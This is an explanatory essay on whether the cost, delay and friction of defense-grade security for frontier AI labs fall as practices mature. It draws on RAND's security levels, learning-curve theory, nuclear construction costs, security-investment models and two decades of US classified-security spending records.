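# Does the overhead of high-assurance security fall as practices mature?

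## What security overhead is and what it would mean for it to fall

Security overhead is the extra expense, delay and slower work that result from security measures. Even a password policy adds some. High-assurance security adds far more, because engineers must build and check it to withstand highly capable attackers, such as state intelligence services, and produce evidence that it does. Armed forces and their contractors have used this kind of security for decades, but frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, mostly have not. People who debate whether these labs should adopt it disagree about whether the overhead falls with experience.

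NIST's *Security Assurance*, a glossary page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives one definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a security claim has been or will be achieved. NIST's *System Assurance* defines it as confidence that a system works as intended and contains no exploitable vulnerabilities, whether planted or accidental. *Assurance and Trustworthiness*, a copy of NIST guidance, distinguishes assurance from security functionality, which is the features and procedures themselves. A lock is functionality, the test report on it is assurance, and a buyer pays for both. Assurance can be expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies' safety and security, estimates that the most basic grade of audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the two most demanding grades several million dollars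 a year, with very high uncertainty.

### The five security levels

Much of the discussion about AI labs uses a security scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organization. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's restrictions. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale from weights to research know-how and reprinted its descriptions of attackers, which include a rough size for a single operation.

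| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, the lab's own insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
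| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion |

RAND defines the top level more tentatively than the others. A system at one of the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attacker, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures that experts thought it would need, including those from the levels below. Level 3 calls for two independent layers of security, level 4 for four, and level 5 for eight. Cost and effort rise steeply across the levels, and in 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet achievable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the working burden as minimal at levels 1 and 2 and noticeable at level 3, and they expect it to reshape how an organization operates at levels 4 and 5. "Defense-grade" security for an AI lab usually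 means those top two levels. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most labs in May 2025 were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of level 4.

### Money, delay and friction

The most visible part of overhead is the money spent on staff, buildings and hardware. In the policy essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, expects full-scale data centers at level 5 to need tens of billions of dollars. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a specification for the level by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), lists some of what would go into such a building, including radio shielding, entrance vestibules that stop one person from slipping in behind another, shielded equipment racks, and pairs of network encryption devices from two different suppliers.

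Delay is time spent waiting for permission or for construction. A lab that hires an engineer for sensitive work may have to keep that engineer away from it until investigators finish a background check. Thiergart considers the US government's clearance process too slow for the AI industry to use. Isolated facilities need specialized construction and a strict approval process, which can take years, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. These delays leave equipment idle or make a model come out after a competitor's, and little of this shows up as a security expense.

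Friction is the daily slowing of work already under way. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, computers with direct access to the most sensitive weights run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Researchers used to changing a script and rerunning it immediately would first have to get the change tested and signed. Large data transfers out of the protected area must go on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues concede may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Restricted access slows people too. Intelligence agencies split information into compartments so that no insider sees everything, and Thiergart thinks the extreme form of this would bring AI labs "prohibitive productivity costs", since researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects.

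Friction is also the hardest part to measure, because an experiment that a researcher decided not to run doesn't appear in any budget. A lab can sometimes reduce one part of overhead by increasing another. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with authorized access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought infeasible or unjustified. RAND argued that better-engineered interfaces, which let staff use the weights without being able to copy them, would ease much of the conflict. A lab that builds such interfaces spends more on security but loses less speed, so its total overhead may fall.

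### Tools and procedures

Five terms come up repeatedly in the evidence on cost.

In a zero trust design, the system checks the identity, device and permission behind every request, wherever on the network it comes from. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* describes a shift from defending wide network perimeters to defending individual resources or small groups of them. RAND ties its levels to a government maturity scale for zero trust, from "Traditional" at level 1 to "Optimal" at level 4.

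A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, so that even someone who controls the operating system should be unable to read them. Computing this way is called confidential computing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored it for protecting weights but thought it was not ready for production in mid-2024, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial AI chips in 2026.

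A compliance enclave, unlike other technologies called enclaves, is a ready-made, walled-off computing environment that already meets a government security standard. A company moves its sensitive work into it instead of upgrading its whole network.

Accreditation is official approval of a system after it has been checked against a standard. In US government practice, nobody may use a system until an official grants an authorization to operate (ATO), formally accepting the risk of running it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches a similar process for AI developers, in which the developer determines how much harm a breach could do, writes a security plan, undergoes an outside assessment, obtains the authorization, then monitors the system and renews the authorization. Under reciprocity, one authority accepts another's assessment, so the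 developer doesn't have to repeat it.

Security operations is the day-to-day work of watching systems, sorting alerts and responding to intrusions. From level 2 upward, RAND's benchmark includes having qualified staff available at all times. Much of the cost is wages, and it recurs every year, so security operations is an obvious place to look for savings from automation.

### Why "is it getting cheaper?" has several answers

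Unit cost is a better measure than total spending of whether practice makes security cheaper, provided that the units are alike. Total spending mostly depends on how much there is to protect. Suppose a lab secures one site for $100 million and, five years later, secures four more for $60 million each. Its spending has risen from $100 million to $240 million, even though the cost per site has fallen by 40 percent.

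The price of a lab's first site also includes one-time costs, such as design, staff training and mistakes. A second site will probably cost less for that reason alone. A learning curve describes a different effect, the fall in unit cost as cumulative experience grows, which would also make the tenth site cost less than the fifth. Even if an industry has built a hundred secure facilities, a lab that has built none benefits from that experience only if contractors, written standards or former employees bring it to the lab.

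Measuring security overhead as a share of budget can also mislead. A lab that spends $100 million of a $1 billion budget on security spends 10 percent. If the budget grows to $10 billion and security spending to $400 million, the share falls to 4 percent, although the lab pays four times as much and its locks, guards and audits may be no cheaper. The share shows whether the lab can afford its security, but a falling share is weak evidence that practices have matured, because growth in the rest of the business can produce the same decline.

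The most important distinction is between a fixed requirement and constant protection. A fixed requirement is a security specification that stays the same from year to year, so the cost of meeting it can be compared over time. Constant protection means holding an attacker's chance of success steady as attackers improve, which may take more controls each year. The two costs can move in opposite directions. If every control becomes 10 percent cheaper each year but a lab needs 15 percent more controls each year, the cost of constant protection rises by about 3.5 percent a year while the cost of the original controls falls by 10 percent.

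RAND's levels contain both ideas, so the two are easy to confuse. RAND defines level 3 in terms of an attacker, but its benchmark for that level is a list of measures. A lab could meet the 2024 list in 2030 and compare prices, but by then the list might no longer satisfy the definition. RAND expected its benchmarks to need corrections over time and warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. The attacker descriptions are also less stable than their dollar figures suggest, since a hacker with better tools can do more with $10,000 and several weeks. A lab that "stays at level 3" may therefore be doing the same things every year or doing steadily more.

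### Two opposing claims

The case that overhead falls rests on practice, standards and automation. People who have built one secure facility know which design decisions delay approval of the next. Standards let organizations reuse one another's work. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, wrote their draft as changes to an existing NIST catalog of controls, so a lab already following the catalog can see what it still has to add. Once a chip maker has designed a protection into a processor, every customer can use it without repeating the research. RAND observes that organizations get various protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and on this view much of today's specialist security will eventually arrive the same way. Automation would then reduce the remaining labor. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions automation and spreading the initial investment over many years as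 ways to lower the cost of audits. The strongest version of the claim is that these savings outpace new demands.

One argument against falling overhead is that attackers gain from experience too. A state agency that has paid to find a software flaw can use it against many targets at little extra cost, as RAND points out, and techniques that once took an elite team become accessible to others. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that current AI systems also strain existing defenses, especially when they work as agents with tools. Nevo expects attackers to adopt such tools sooner than defenders, who must evaluate a product, obtain approvals and coordinate before installing it. If Nevo is right, overhead reinforces itself, because the delays that security imposes also slow improvements to security. Labs' assets are also becoming more valuable, which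 gives attackers reason to spend more. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges in its cost estimate that higher stakes may justify more spending on audits and cancel the savings.

Both claims can be true, the first about a fixed requirement and the second about constant protection. The disagreement is about which effect is larger, and different observations bear on each. Falling prices for an unchanged specification would support the optimists, provided inspectors were still doing their checks. The support would be stronger if prices kept falling well past the first few attempts. Shorter waits for approval would also support them if the checks were no looser, as would a hardware enclave that protects a program as well as its predecessor did but slows it less.

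The pessimists' case would be stronger if the time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use by attackers, were shrinking. It would also be stronger if successive editions of a standard added controls faster than the overhead of the old ones falls, or if intrusions succeeded as often as before against organizations that have kept adding defenses. A rise in total security spending, which people often cite, supports neither side by itself, because there may just be more to protect.

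For a lab deciding whether to adopt defense-grade security now or later, it matters whose experience lowers the price. If costs fall because other organizations practice, a lab that waits will pay less, and in the meantime it avoids the competitive disadvantage that Nevo sees for any company that invests heavily in security when its competitors don't. If costs fall mainly through a lab's own practice, waiting only postpones the expensive first attempt, and the lab may be in more of a hurry by then. Waiting also leaves the weights exposed to theft, which better security later can't undo. Nevo proposes developing the tools now and leaving open when to deploy them. The task force behind the draft standard has the same aim, and in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* it hopes labs will be able to activate level 5 within three to six months of choosing to.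 That would require an early start on whatever takes longest, such as shielded buildings and new security features in chips, so labs have less room to wait for those to get cheaper.

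## Theory: learning curves and a requirement that moves

### Wright's law

The standard theory of how practice lowers cost comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American engineer, reported that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labor needed to build the next one fell by 20 percent. Researchers later found the same pattern across whole industries, according to Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*. Wright's law puts it in a formula:

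Y = aX^b

Y is the cost of the Xth unit, a is the cost of the first, and b is a negative number that sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^b. For Wright's learning rate of 20 percent, b is about −0.32. At that rate, if the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labor, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200.

Under Wright's law, costs fall as more units are built, and time matters only because it allows more to be built. A factory that saves 20 percent with each doubling gets its first saving from one extra aircraft, but after a thousand aircraft it has to build a thousand more for the next. Learning is therefore much less visible in mature technologies, as Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018) point out in *Wright meets Markowitz*. They cite a survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between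 5 and 40 percent, but they add that many technologies never get cheaper, as has mostly been the case for minerals and fossil fuels.

Learning rates are also hard to measure. A simple curve attributes every saving made in the same period to practice, including savings that came from research. Ouassou and colleagues found that the uncertainty in a published rate is often as large as the rate itself. They warn that the law holds only for technologies already on the market, and that costs may rise before then. Security Level 5, which RAND judged unachievable in 2024, may still be at that stage.

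Some parts of a product may not get cheaper with practice, and over time they make up most of its cost. Suppose that 60 percent of the cost of a secure site falls by 20 percent with each doubling and the other 40 percent stays fixed. After ten doublings, the first part costs 89 percent less, but the whole site costs only 54 percent less, and further practice can save little. The fixed part plausibly includes guards and night-shift analysts. In one study of hydrogen production that Ouassou and colleagues review, personnel costs did not fall with experience.

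### What helps learning and what blocks it

People who repeat a job make fewer mistakes and find shortcuts. A standard design lets them reuse drawings and test results, and stable requirements keep those results valid. Suppliers that serve many customers gain experience faster than any one customer could. A one-off project, however, ends before anyone can apply its lessons. Engineers who leave take unwritten knowledge with them, and a rule change can force a team to redesign something that inspectors had already approved.

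Cost reductions also depend on how far experience spreads. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026), a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, distinguishes global from local learning. Mass-produced goods such as battery packs get cheaper for buyers everywhere. Installation, permits and construction depend on local workers and rules, so those costs fall mainly where people keep building. The non-equipment costs of rooftop solar, for example, are still much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia. By analogy, a security feature in a mass-produced chip should become cheaper for every lab, while shielded buildings and government approvals may become cheaper only where builders and officials do such work regularly.

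Secrecy probably slows the spread further. Atouife and Jenkins list joint ventures, equipment suppliers and employees who change firms among the ways that manufacturing knowledge spreads. High-assurance security deliberately restricts some of these channels, since a contractor who has built a classified facility can't publish the plans.

The theory also implies a risk for labs that wait for lower prices. Ouassou and colleagues explain that if a planner assumes costs fall with time, the cheapest plan may be to postpone all investment for a decade. But if costs fall only with use, they won't fall while everyone waits. This could easily happen with security that only frontier labs need, because there are few of them.

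### Nuclear power: costs that rose with experience

Nuclear construction is the best-known case of costs rising with experience. Across 107 US plants, costs more than doubled each time the country's cumulative capacity doubled, according to Van Doren's *Nuclear Power*, which reviews research by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. In Wright's terms, the learning rate was below minus 100 percent. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first one, which is hard to explain by new designs alone.

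One explanation is that safety rules became stricter, so a newer plant is a different product from its predecessor even if both generate the same power. But MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, a news article about the research, reports that rule changes account for only some of the excess cost. Van Doren emphasizes another explanation, a decline in on-site "materials deployment productivity", which is roughly how much material a given amount of labor puts in place. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite records in which indirect costs, such as engineering done away from the site, account for 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987.

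Reactor costs rose in France even though its centralized decisions, standardized reactors and stable regulation should have prevented many of these problems. Arnulf Grubler's 2010 paper, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that reactors built after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per unit of capacity as those of 1974. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque challenged the size of that increase, using construction costs that France's national audit office published in 2012. They agreed that costs rose as France kept moving to larger reactors, but found that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type.

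In *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, rejects the idea that nuclear power has "intrinsic negative learning". The French reanalysis supports it on that point, as does South Korean evidence that Atouife and Jenkins cite as a sign that local learning can succeed. The American record is still a warning for anyone planning secure data centers, which are also large, inspected buildings adapted to their sites. Repeating a design doesn't guarantee savings if site work gets slower or paperwork grows.

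Coal plants show the effect of a moving requirement more clearly. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that US construction costs per kilowatt fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then leveled off. They attribute the reversal at least partly to pollution controls. Builders may have remained just as good at building the older kind of plant, which regulations no longer allowed.

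### The price of a control and the number needed

Security costs can be split in the same way:

cost of constant protection = unit cost of a control × amount of control required

Practice lowers the unit cost of security, while better attackers raise the amount required. That amount includes additional controls, stricter versions of existing ones, and more frequent checks. If the requirement is fixed, overhead changes only with the unit cost.

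Suppose the learning rate is 20 percent and experience doubles every two years. The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from security data. Unit cost then falls by 20 percent every two years, or about 10.6 percent a year. Overhead falls only if the requirement grows by less than about 11.8 percent a year, because 0.894 × 1.118 is about 1. If the requirement grows by 30 percent a year, overhead rises by about 16 percent a year. After five years, the original controls would cost 43 percent less, but keeping protection constant would cost more than twice as much.

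The result is sensitive to the learning rate. The table keeps the two-year doubling and uses the lowest and highest learning rates that Way and colleagues report.

| Learning rate | Change in unit cost per year | Growth in requirement that cancels the saving | Change in overhead per year if the requirement grows 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.5% | 2.6% | +27% |
| 20% | −10.6% | 11.8% | +16% |
| 40% | −22.5% | 29.1% | +1% |

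Experience also has to grow quickly. If it doubles every five years instead of every two, a 20 percent learning rate lowers unit cost by only 4.4 percent a year. A lab's own growing requirement cannot supply enough experience to lower its total cost. Doubling its controls might make each one 20 percent cheaper, but the lab would pay 60 percent more in total. For total cost to fall, the lab has to benefit from experience elsewhere, and that experience must grow considerably faster than the lab's requirement.

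A lab that builds one or two secure sites doubles its own cumulative output at most once. At a 20 percent learning rate, the second site would cost 20 percent less than the first, but the lab would have to build a fourth to get another 20 percent reduction. Forecasts based on so few examples are also unreliable. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes learning curves for fusion as poorly constrained because nobody has deployed any plants. Cost estimators borrow evidence from other large projects instead, although much of the most useful data is confidential. Anyone forecasting the price of a level 5 data center has much the same problem.

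Rapid budget growth reduces security's share of spending but doesn't shorten the delays it causes. A two-month wait for approval costs more as the equipment left idle becomes more valuable. A fast-growing lab might therefore find security more affordable but also more obstructive as it grows.

### How much security is worth buying

The two-factor model holds protection constant, but a company might reasonably choose to accept more risk, or less. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's 2002 model, the standard starting point in security economics, asks how much a company should spend. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) restate it in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*. The company knows the probability p of an attack, the probability v that an attack would succeed with existing defenses, and the loss ℓ from a breach. Spending a further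 amount z lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company chooses z to maximize its expected net benefit:

(v − S(z, v))pℓ − z

Security spending should stop when another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. For the two families of breach functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vpℓ.

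A numerical example shows why total spending is a poor guide to the price of security. Suppose an attack is certain, has a 50 percent chance of success and would cost the company $20 million if it succeeded, for an expected loss of $10 million. One of the simplest breach functions is S = v/(kz + 1), where z is the investment in millions of dollars and k measures how much protection a million dollars buys. Under this function, the best investment is as follows.

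| Protection per dollar (k) | Best investment | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $2.07 million | 35% |
| 0.4 | $2.50 million | 25% |
| 1 | $2.16 million | 16% |
| 2 | $1.74 million | 11% |

The cost of protection halves between the first and second rows, and the company should spend more because security has become a better purchase. The cost also halves between the last two rows, but there the company should spend less. It ends up safer in both cases.

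The original model covers a single period and counts only the company's own losses, so it poorly suits the theft of AI weights, which could harm everyone else. Callegaro and colleagues extend it over time, with attacks that arrive in clusters and security that loses value as it becomes obsolete. If security depreciates by 20 percent a year, a lab with $100 million worth must spend $20 million a year to maintain it. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) presents another multi-period version, in which a technological shift can lower the optimal level of spending. Neither extension establishes whether overhead will rise or fall, because the rate of obsolescence and the effect of new technology are inputs.

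In Gordon and Loeb's model, the attacker also never reacts to the defense. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds an attacker who pays c for each attempt, gains G from a breach, and continues only while attacking is profitable. This attacker gives up if each attempt's chance of success is below 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to c/G when c is small relative to G. Ebel and Mitra call the defender's cost of getting the chance of success below that threshold the price of deterrence. A defender facing this attacker should generally spend much more than is optimal in Gordon and Loeb's model.

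The threshold falls as attacks get cheaper. If an attempt costs a thousandth of the prize, the defender must reduce its chance of success to about 0.1 percent, and if attempts become ten times cheaper, to about 0.01 percent. The cost of that improvement depends heavily on the breach function. Starting from a 50 percent chance of success, the function in the table above requires about ten times as much investment to reach the lower threshold as the higher one. Gordon and Loeb's other family, in which investment lowers the chance exponentially, requires only 37 percent more. Theory can't establish which function better describes a frontier lab. Ebel and Mitra also assume that the attacker wants a profit, but a state that values a model's weights enormously may be impossible to deter at any price the lab can pay.

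### When both sides invest more

The offense–defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined how it changes with investment in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. In their model, a system contains N software flaws, the attacker has the effort to find A of them, and the defender has the effort to find and fix D. The expected number that only the attacker finds is

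A × (N − D)/N

as long as neither side has found everything. Take a system with 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 that the defender missed. At 50 each, the number rises to 25, but at 90 each it falls back to 9, and at 100 it reaches zero. More investment on both sides first favors the attacker, who benefits from gaps, and later the defender, who runs out of gaps to close.

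The model assumes that the attacker's and defender's discoveries are uncorrelated, that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort, and that nobody introduces new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still holds with correlated discoveries and diminishing returns. New flaws are a bigger problem, because the defender must find them faster than programmers create them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense.

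Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that repeated testing and repair will eventually cover every attack in a finite set, provided that each remaining attack has some minimum chance of discovery in every round, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With a thousand possible attacks and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, their formula guarantees a 95 percent chance of full coverage within 991 rounds. Ten times as many attacks would take only 23 percent more rounds. If the set keeps growing, however, the defender can eventually stop each particular attack and still have at least one uncovered at any given time.

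Defenders may be able to absorb some growth in attacks with few added defenses. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models a series of defenses that an attacker must get through in a single attempt. If each defense fails with probability p, an attempt gets through n of them with probability p^n, so each added defense reduces the chance of a breach by the same factor. With ten defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attackers together have about a 0.1 percent chance of a breach. Keeping the risk at that level against ten times as many attempts takes only about three more defenses.

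In the two-factor model, this would help defenders even if attempts increased tenfold every year. Adding about three defenses a year would be a smaller percentage increase each time, so after five years the growth would drop below the illustrative break-even rate of 11.8 percent and overhead would start to fall. But Lohn points out that each defense may also slow work or annoy users, so even a few might be hard to add without hurting productivity.

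Better attackers are a bigger problem than more attackers. If each defense failed 60 percent of the time instead of 43 percent, the same lab would need 17 defenses instead of ten. Attackers who learn could be worse still. Lohn considers an extreme case in which an attacker who beats a defense once can beat it every time after that. Getting through ten defenses then takes an average of only about 13 failed attempts, compared with thousands when attempts are independent, so the lab has to detect the attacker and repair its defenses before the attacker gets through them all.

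Speed can change the outcome too. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that attract more and more attackers until the defender finds and patches them. Both finding and patching must outpace the growth in attackers, or the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. In one example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, while the defender finds flaws at 0.25 and patches them at 0.20, net of new arrivals. The average flaw is exploited 34 times. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises attacker growth to 0.55 and patching to 1.20, but finding only to 0.50. Finding is now slower than attacker growth, so the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. The rates are illustrative, and the expected number is infinite because of rare flaws that stay open for a very long time. Still, the example shows that equal improvements needn't preserve security, and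 that a lab could spend heavily on faster patching and gain little if finding flaws is the slower step.

In the model in Bono's *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers and defenders converge on a steady level of spending, though it may be a costly one. Attackers direct their effort at whatever defenses are already in place, so investment in defense partly provokes more investment in attack. Sharing information about attacks across systems can cancel the advantage that attackers get from having more places to strike. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) instead lets both sides' capabilities accumulate and finds that the attacker's advantage in the worst system-wide losses compounds. The two conclusions depend on different assumptions about how capability grows.

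Lohn argues in another paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), that asking which side the offense-defense balance favors is probably not very useful, partly because the term has so many meanings. Whether overhead rises or falls is a narrower question, but theory can't answer it without data. Over the usual range of learning rates, required controls would have to grow by anywhere from under 3 percent to almost 30 percent a year to cancel the savings, and none of these models includes a measured value for either the savings or the growth in controls.

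## Accounting records: what classified security and financial controls cost over the years

Two long accounting records can supply some of the missing data. From 1995 to 2017, US agencies estimated the cost of protecting classified information. Accounting researchers have studied the cost of complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of corporate frauds. Section 404 requires listed companies to assess the controls on their own accounts, and the larger ones to also pay an outside auditor to test those controls. Classified security is much closer to what a frontier lab would need, but the data on Section 404 are much better.

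### Two decades of spending on secrets

The Information Security Oversight Office's *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities* lists the first eleven years of estimates. The office, part of the US National Archives, supervises how federal agencies handle classified information and asked them what they spent on vetting staff, guarding buildings, securing computer systems, training and administration. The Defense Department made a single estimate for industry, meaning contractors that do classified work, from a sample of companies that volunteered their figures. The table below adds later years from the office's other reports. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the conversion to 2017 prices uses the US consumer price index.

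| Fiscal year | Government | Government, 2017 prices | Industry | Industry, 2017 prices | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.71 | 4.4 | 2.93 | 4.7 | First estimates |
| 1997 | 3.38 | 5.2 | 0.69 | 1.1 | Larger sample of contractors |
| 2001 | 4.71 | 6.5 | 0.77 | 1.1 | |
| 2007 | 8.65 | 10.2 | 1.26 | 1.5 | |
| 2011 | 11.36 | 12.4 | 1.26 | 1.4 | |
| 2012 | 9.77 | 10.4 | 1.19 | 1.3 | |
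| 2013 | 11.63 | 12.2 | 1.07 | 1.1 | Intelligence agencies added |
| 2014 | 14.98 | 15.5 | 1.13 | 1.2 | Wider Defense Department count |
| 2017 | 18.39 | 18.4 | 1.49 | 1.5 | |

The government spent 80 percent more on classified security in fiscal 2017 than in fiscal 2007, after adjusting for inflation, while contractors spent about $1.5 billion in both years. The records don't separate the unit cost of controls from the amount of control, so neither comparison shows how the price of security changed.

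Agencies bought more security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many of them acquired secure facilities for the first time. Spending on physical security rose by 50 percent in fiscal 2005, as agencies built secure rooms for handling intelligence and upgraded the protection of field offices. They also hired more guards and raised guards' pay. The Information Security Oversight Office reported a single sum for the extra guards and the higher pay, so its figures don't separate growth in the quantity of security from growth in its unit cost.

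The amount of classified material also grew. Agencies spent about $150 million on declassification in fiscal 1997, or 4.4 percent of the government's total spending on classified security, and $103 million, or 0.6 percent, in fiscal 2017. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* warns that cutting this work raises the long-term cost of guarding buildings and computer systems, because the records inside them stay classified. Some of the growth in spending therefore comes from protecting old records that were never declassified. An AI lab would have less of this problem if it could delete old models.

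The Information Security Oversight Office published its cost estimates only as totals, although a cost per cleared person or per approved facility would be more informative. Its *2007 Report to the President* lists 233,639 original classification decisions, which are first-time rulings that a piece of information is secret. In fiscal 2017 there were 58,501. The total cost per decision was about $37,000 in 2007 and $314,000 in 2017. This increase is a poor measure of overhead because much of the money protects older secrets, and in 2017 staff also made some 49 million decisions to carry existing classified information over into new documents.

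The breakdown by category shows where the government's spending grew. The amounts are again in billions of dollars and are not adjusted for inflation, which was about 26 percent between 2005 and 2017.

| Category | 2005 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified computer systems | 3.6 | 7.57 | 6.59 |
| Management, oversight and planning | 1.2 | 2.42 | 5.45 |
| Physical security | 1.0 | 2.20 | 2.63 |
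| Personnel security | 1.15 | 1.49 | 2.14 |
| Training and awareness | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Classification management | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Declassification | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Management, oversight and planning grew fastest, to 30 percent of the total. This growth resembles the rise in indirect costs that helped make American nuclear plants more expensive, though part of it may come from changes in bookkeeping. In fiscal 2016 this category rose by $1.80 billion while computer systems fell by $1.68 billion. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President* for that year attributes part of the increase to one agency's better understanding of which costs belonged in the category, and the decrease mainly to the timing of purchases and upgrades. The two changes are so close in size that some computer spending may have been reclassified as management, oversight and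 planning.

### Breaks in the count

The contractor figures from the 1990s are the least reliable. Industry's estimate fell by 73 percent between 1996 and 1997, from $2.6 billion to $693 million. In a letter to Congress, the Information Security Oversight Office (1998) said the likely reasons were that the new estimate drew on a much larger pool of companies and that defense contractors had been merging. Mergers may have produced real savings, since a combined company needs only one security department. But they also lowered the estimate because the method multiplied the sample's costs by the number of contractors. If ten contractors merge into five and the average cost in the sample stays the same, the estimate halves without any savings.

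The office's annual report for 1997 nevertheless presented the result as an overall decrease in the classification system's cost. David Skaggs, the congressman who first requested the figures, was more cautious and called them "still too soft" to show whether savings had begun. A year later the industry estimate roughly doubled, to $1.37 billion. The Information Security Oversight Office (1999) considered this very likely the most accurate figure so far, again because of the sample. In 2005 the estimate rose by another 85 percent, and the Defense Department couldn't explain why because its collection method left no room for comments. Since the estimates can change this much, steady contractor spending between 2007 and 2017 is poor evidence that maturing practices offset rising demands.

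Government cost figures are also hard to compare across years. Agencies reported 28 percent higher costs in 1997 than in 1996, and the office collecting the figures thought they had become better at estimating. Its instructions told agencies to count a cost only if at least 51 percent of the resource served classified work. A small change in how an agency used its computers could therefore add their cost to the total or remove it.

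The published totals excluded the intelligence agencies until fiscal 2013, which affects any comparison between 2007 and 2017. ExecutiveGov, a news site, put these agencies' share of the 2013 total at about $1.87 billion. Without them, the 2013 figure is $9.76 billion, almost identical to the $9.77 billion of 2012, so the apparent 19 percent increase came entirely from counting more agencies. In fiscal 2016 they accounted for 14 percent of the total. If their share was the same in 2017, the rest of the government spent about $15.8 billion that year, and the increase since 2007 after inflation is about 55 percent rather than 80 percent.

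The other change came in fiscal 2014, when the Defense Department's estimate for protecting classified computer systems rose from $3.4 billion to $6.6 billion. The Information Security Oversight Office attributed much of the increase to new safeguards after serious security breaches. The Federation of American Scientists (2015) traces major policy changes in this period to the WikiLeaks disclosures of 2010. Users of classified networks now had to prove their identity in two ways. Agencies also monitored users continuously to catch insider threats, and restricted the removal of disks and other media. The security requirements clearly grew in this case, because the government demanded more controls after a breach revealed a weakness.

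But the department had also changed what it counted. Its earlier estimates covered about 25 budget items directly concerned with computer security. In 2014 it added "an additional 40 percent" from other items, such as command and control. The wider count would explain more than half of the $3.2 billion increase, whether that means 40 percent on top of the old items or 40 percent of the new total. After reviewing the data, the office also concluded that part of the growth had happened a year earlier. The new safeguards did cost money, but the published figures greatly exaggerate how suddenly spending rose, and probably how much.

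### Why the series ended

In 2005 the office believed its stable method gave a good indication of trends in total cost. It was much less confident in its report for fiscal 2017. Nobody could audit or reconstruct the agencies' submissions, and the office admitted that this undermined the whole reporting process. Agencies struggled to separate the cost of protecting secrets from the cost of ordinary building and computer security, much of which they would have paid anyway.

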